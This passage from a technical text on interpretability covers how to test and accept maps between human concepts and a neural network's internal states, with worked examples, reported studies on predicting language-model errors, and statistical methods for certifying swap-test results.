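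Christiano and colleagues raise the deeper objection that the concepts that predict best may not include diamonds or thieves at all. A network might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, though Christiano and colleagues worry more about messier differences than about differences in level of detail. People who adopted the network's concepts could predict the video very well and still not know how to answer the question about the diamond. Jenner doubts that simple extensions of these diagrams will define the direct translator and thinks some important structure is missing.

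### How far can a concept be extended safely?

Suppose a method could extend human concepts automatically, using only labelled examples from an "easy set" of cases that people understand. Two modest guarantees seem desirable. The resulting map should be *conservative*, outputting "yes" only when the true answer is yes, and *helpful*, outputting "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Together, these guarantees make every new "yes" certain to be right, so we can add it to the easy set and run the method again. If the true answer is yes in 1,000 cases and people can label 100 of them, the method will find the other 900 in at most 900 rounds. A finite set of easy examples would then be enough to decide every case, however unfamiliar.

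This seems like too much, because how a concept should extend often depends on what people care about. If an operation turned a pet dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it could no longer digest ordinary food. Nobody would care if the same were done to a diamond. A method would need information about people's purposes to know that "healthy" shouldn't extend to the mirrored dog while "in the vault" can extend to the mirrored diamond, and labels for easy factual questions don't seem to contain that information. The last step of the argument, that no automatic method can have both guarantees, is informal and not a proof.

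One objection is that the argument assumes its conclusion. Each round needs a network that has computed something useful about cases beyond the current easy set. It is a very strong assumption that such a network can always be found, however large the easy set becomes, and without one the process would stop early.

Another objection is that a concept needn't apply to every case. The map could return "unclear" for the mirror-image dog, and a planner could choose only plans with a clear "yes". Defenders of the argument reply that recognising where a concept stops being clear also requires knowing what people care about. That may be true near the boundary, but in many cases the only difficulty is observing what happened. If a thief has replaced the diamond with glass, "the diamond is in the vault" is plainly false, even if nobody can tell from the video.

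The objections weaken the claim of impossibility, but repeatedly extending a real map is still risky because the map is not guaranteed to be free of error. Small error rates add up over many rounds, and each wrong "yes" is treated as a correct label in later rounds. Anyone who extends a map this way needs new labels from an independent source at each stage, such as a physical inspection of the vault. If no such source exists, leaving the states unmapped is safer.

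## Deciding whether to accept the map

Accepting a map means accepting a claim about the network, and these claims vary in strength. The weakest is that a state contains a concept. A stronger claim is that the network uses the concept, and a still stronger one is that the map predicts what the network will do on untested inputs. A researcher can therefore test the claims from weakest to strongest, stop at the first failure, and accept only the claims that passed.

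### Three conditions for representation

The order starts from the three conditions for representation given earlier: information, use and the possibility of error. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives a test for each.

*Information.* A probe predicts the concept accurately on new inputs.

To test whether the model uses a concept, the researcher removes it from the state and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a language model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model relies on information in the state about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two verbs to about 50% each. If the model switched to "was" instead, its output would also be worse, but this wouldn't be evidence that it uses that information.

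Removing the concept should make every plausible probe for it less certain, because the network may not read the concept in the same way as any one probe. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample. Probes for other concepts should keep giving roughly the same answers. Random changes of the same size show how much drift in those answers to tolerate.

In the 13-variable network, holding H1 and H2 at zero makes pair 1-2 count as "same" every time. The network then gets 8 of the 16 inputs wrong, the 8 where that pair is "different".

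To test whether a network's state can misrepresent a concept, the researcher takes inputs that the network gets wrong, changes the state to encode the concept's correct value, and checks whether the output improves. Harding imagines BERT classifying "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the cause, changing the state until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

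Philosophers disagree about this last condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Testing for it is still useful, because the test shows whether the map can explain the network's mistakes. A map that fails the test may still describe how the network handles other inputs correctly.

### Necessity, selectivity and coverage

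*Necessity* means that the network does worse without the part of the state that the map points to. A map can fail this test for a harmless reason, since the network may keep a second copy of the concept elsewhere. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) looked for gender in BERT's states for short biographies, using an ordinary linear classifier and LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts. Probes could read gender from either method's subspace as well as from the whole state. But removing the classifier's subspace left a lot of information about gender, whereas removing LEACE's left almost none.

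If removing a concept does not hurt the network's performance, the researcher should train a new probe on the remaining representation. If that probe still finds the concept, the test is inconclusive, as with the deletions that Lovering and Pavlick tried. The new probe needs data that was not used to fit the removal, because LEACE guarantees only that no linear probe can find the concept in the data it was fitted on. Naowarat and colleagues found that some information about the concept remained in unseen data.

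*Selectivity* here means that changing one concept leaves unrelated concepts unchanged. (Hewitt and Liang use the word for how much more accurate a probe is on the real task than on a control task.) The ontology determines which side effects are acceptable. Changing "dog" to "cat" should leave "animal" true, while changing "dog" to "truck" should make it false.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter. Most sparse autoencoder features predicted only one of the four concepts, so they looked selective. But changing the top feature for one concept often shifted several other concepts, even though the effects of changing different features hardly interacted. Showing that two features have independent effects therefore doesn't establish that either is selective. Testing selectivity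 requires measuring all the relevant concepts after each intervention.

*Coverage* has two parts: the share of the ontology's concepts that the map locates, and the share of the network's relevant states for which the map's claims hold. (The coverage score in concept induction measures something else.) A score means little without these figures. Simple shares can mislead, though, because one missing concept that affects a dangerous decision may matter more than ten harmless ones.

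The map also has to do clearly better than one fitted to an untrained network, since flexible maps can pass swap tests even when the network's weights are random. The comparison is fair only if both maps come from the same class and are fitted with the same amount of data and the same number of attempts.

### The order of the tests

| Test | Passes if | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe beats its controls on held-out inputs | Leave the concept unmapped at this layer |
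| Untrained network | The same search scores clearly lower on random weights | Reject the map and try a more restricted class |
| Use | Swaps that should change the answer change it as predicted | Keep the map only for reading off the concept |
| Necessity | Removing the concept hurts the task in the expected way | Look for other copies, and don't claim that the network needs this one |
| Selectivity | Other concepts change only where the ontology requires it | Don't use the map for repairs |
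| Possible error | Correcting the concept repairs some mistakes | Don't use the map to explain mistakes |
| Coverage | The map accounts for enough concepts and states for its purpose | Narrow the claim |
| Prediction | The map predicts behaviour on new kinds of input | Narrow the range, or reject the map if no useful range remains |

These criteria can conflict. A larger subspace leaves less of the concept outside it, so removal is more complete, but it is also more likely to include parts of other concepts. A more flexible class of maps may cover more concepts but also score higher on untrained networks. Restricting the inputs usually raises accuracy but lowers coverage.

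The most important criterion depends on the map's purpose. A reviewer checking that gender never influences a decision should put complete removal and coverage ahead of selectivity. Removing too much could cause a false alarm, but overlooking a copy of the gender information could lead the reviewer to approve a biased network. An engineer repairing the network should put selectivity first, because an incomplete repair is easy to notice, while a side effect on another concept may not be obvious. Someone who only wants to read a concept from the network's states can ignore necessity.

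### When the running network gets it wrong

The map of the 13-variable network is perfect on inputs of 0 and 1. Now suppose the inputs can be any real numbers, with X1 − X2 = 200 and X3 − X4 = 1. Both pairs are "different", so the answer should be "yes". But K1 is 199, K2 is 0, K3 is 200 and K4 is 1, so the output is

199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01,

which means "no".

If the numbers in one pair differ by *a* and those in the other differ by a smaller, nonzero amount *b*, the sum before the last ReLU is 0.01*a* − 1.99*b*. The network answers wrongly whenever *a* is more than 199 times *b*. The map therefore holds for whole numbers from 0 to 199 but not from 0 to 200. Limiting real-valued inputs to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't help, since differences of 1 and 0.001 still give the wrong answer.

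A swap can reveal this problem. If we copy H1 and H2 from a run where pair 1-2 differs by 1, the circuit predicts no change, but the answer changes to "yes". This happens because the network's answer depends on the size of the difference, which the map ignores. A probe wouldn't reveal the problem, because H1 and H2 still correctly show that pair 1-2 is "different". Correcting the concept can't repair the answer, since the concept is already right.

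Random testing could easily miss the failure. If each input is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the network is wrong on about one input in 150. A test of 200 random inputs then has about a 26% chance of finding no mistakes.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Prediction is the strongest separate check because it tests what the network does when nobody interferes with it. Swaps use the map's own coordinates, so a parasite feature can pass them even if it plays no part in ordinary runs. Geiger and colleagues compare this check to testing a child who judges whether two shapes match in the same way as whether two faces match. A child with a general idea of sameness should also be able to judge pairs of arrows, so one who can't has at best learned a narrower concept.

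In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tested whether variables located inside a language model can predict when it will be wrong. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks: finding the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, judging whether a price lies between two limits, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter. They then changed details that shouldn't affect the answers, such as the currency, in ten ways.

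Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, works like this for the city task:

1. Use distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate the variable for the country, training only on questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Ask a new question and record the answer, such as "Japan".
3. Copy the country variable from the new question into runs on many of the old ones.
4. Count how often the model now answers "Japan". The higher the share, the more likely it is that the original answer was correct.

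The idea is that a correct answer normally comes through the located variable, so copying the variable should reproduce the answer. Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its own output) and with a probe trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's state at the end of the prompt. The scores are AUROC, with correct answers as the positives. The confidence column gives the best of four versions of the confidence measure.

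| Change to the questions | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| City questions in another language | 90%, 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| An extra option that reads "The correct answer is A" | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
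| Longer Harry Potter passages | 97%, 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten changed settings and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was much less consistent on unchanged questions. On prices, the probe scored 0.955 and the simulation 0.907, but the probe's score fell to 0.63 when the currency changed. A test on unchanged questions alone could therefore have ranked the less reliable method first.

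Simulation's advantage over confidence also grew as the questions became harder for the model. In one version of the city task, the prompt's examples all came from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and both confidence and simulation scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence scored 0.74 while simulation still scored 0.93.

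This evidence is limited because the method predicts whether an answer is right, which is easier than predicting the answer itself. Half the answers in each test set were wrong, so the scores don't show how many false alarms the method would raise when mistakes are rare. The results also depended on how much of the model's computation the researchers understood. For the multiple-choice questions, which range from algebra to law, they knew only how the model picks an option, not how it works out the answer. On the unchanged versions of these questions, simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810.

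Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted the model's mistakes better, but this correlation disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computed them correctly whether or not its final answer was right. If two maps have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues would choose the one that predicts mistakes better.

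### How certain is a score?

Suppose a map passes 190 of 200 swap tests, or 95%. For *n* tests with a success rate of *p*, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Here it runs from about 91.0% to 97.3%. The result supports a claim of at least 90%, but not one of at least 95%.

This interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance and drew them independently from the range the claim covers. Tests that reuse a few inputs in many swaps are not independent. The number of tests is not fixed if the researcher checks the results along the way and stops when they look good. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one ordinary 95% interval misses the true value is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single check. If the researcher searches for failures, the average describes the inputs and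 swaps the search targeted rather than the whole range the claim covers.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives bounds that remain valid in both situations. The researcher first specifies which inputs and interventions the claim covers and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The simplest bound that allows any number of checks is

± √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²),

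where δ is the accepted chance of error. It divides that chance among all possible stopping points. For 200 tests and δ = 0.05 it gives about ±19 points, so 190 successes would support a claim of only about 76%.

A tighter method tests each possible success rate with a bet. To test 90%, the researcher starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true rate is higher. With a stake of 0.5, each success multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.05, and each failure multiplies it by 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.55. If the true rate were 90%, the bet would be fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units would be at most 5%. After 190 successes and 10 failures, the total is about 27 units, which rules out 90% and every lower rate, however often the researcher checked the results. Asiaee's version adjusts the stake as results come in.

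The method mixes targeted tests with ordinary ones so that researchers can search for failures, then weights the results to correct for the targeting. Suppose 1% of swaps always fail and the rest always work, so the true success rate is 99%. If a researcher uses 30% of the tests on the bad swaps and draws the rest at random, only about 69% will succeed. The bad swaps make up 0.7 × 1% + 30% = 30.7% of the tests, so each gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.03. Each other swap gets a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the weighted average is again 99% in expectation.

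Asiaee tried these methods on simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer and agreed with the full network on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify at least 90% agreement, and the simpler bound needed 1,141. For a group of 13 components in GPT-2 Small, the betting method needed 102 tests and the simpler bound needed 1,875.

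Agreement depended heavily on the choice of interventions. For the same simplified network, it fell from 99.0% to 68.9% when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped. Targeted sampling, which follows earlier failures, didn't speed up certification. In one comparison, it took a median of 3,800 tests, while ordinary random sampling took 1,217. Targeted sampling is mainly useful for finding counterexamples.

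Someone who tests many candidate maps and reports the best one needs a further correction. The simplest is to divide the accepted chance of error by the number of candidates, so with 100 candidates, each is tested at 0.05% instead of 5%. No confidence interval can show that the test measures the right thing, because a parasite feature that passes 97% of swaps would also get an excellent result.

### What a report of a map should state

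- The purpose of the map and the exact claim, such as "the state contains this concept" or "the network uses it".
- The network's version, the layer and the position in the input.
- The concepts, their relations, and which relations the map should preserve.
- The range of inputs, including any known failures inside or just outside it.
- The class of maps, how the researcher fitted the map, and how many candidates, layers and settings they tried.
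- Which examples, concepts and interventions they used for fitting, for choosing settings and for the final test.
- Results for the probe's controls and for untrained networks given the same search.
- The network's ordinary accuracy, and IIA both overall and on swaps that should change the answer.
- The effect of removing each concept, and how much of it a new probe could still find.
- The side effects of each intervention, with a list of the other concepts measured.
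- Coverage of the ontology and of the network's states, with the unmapped concepts named.
- Predictions made before testing new kinds of input, and how they turned out.
- The distribution of interventions, the number of tests and the interval, with the stopping rule and any weighting or correction for multiple candidates.
- The pass marks set in advance, any later changes to them, and the decision to accept, narrow or reject the map.
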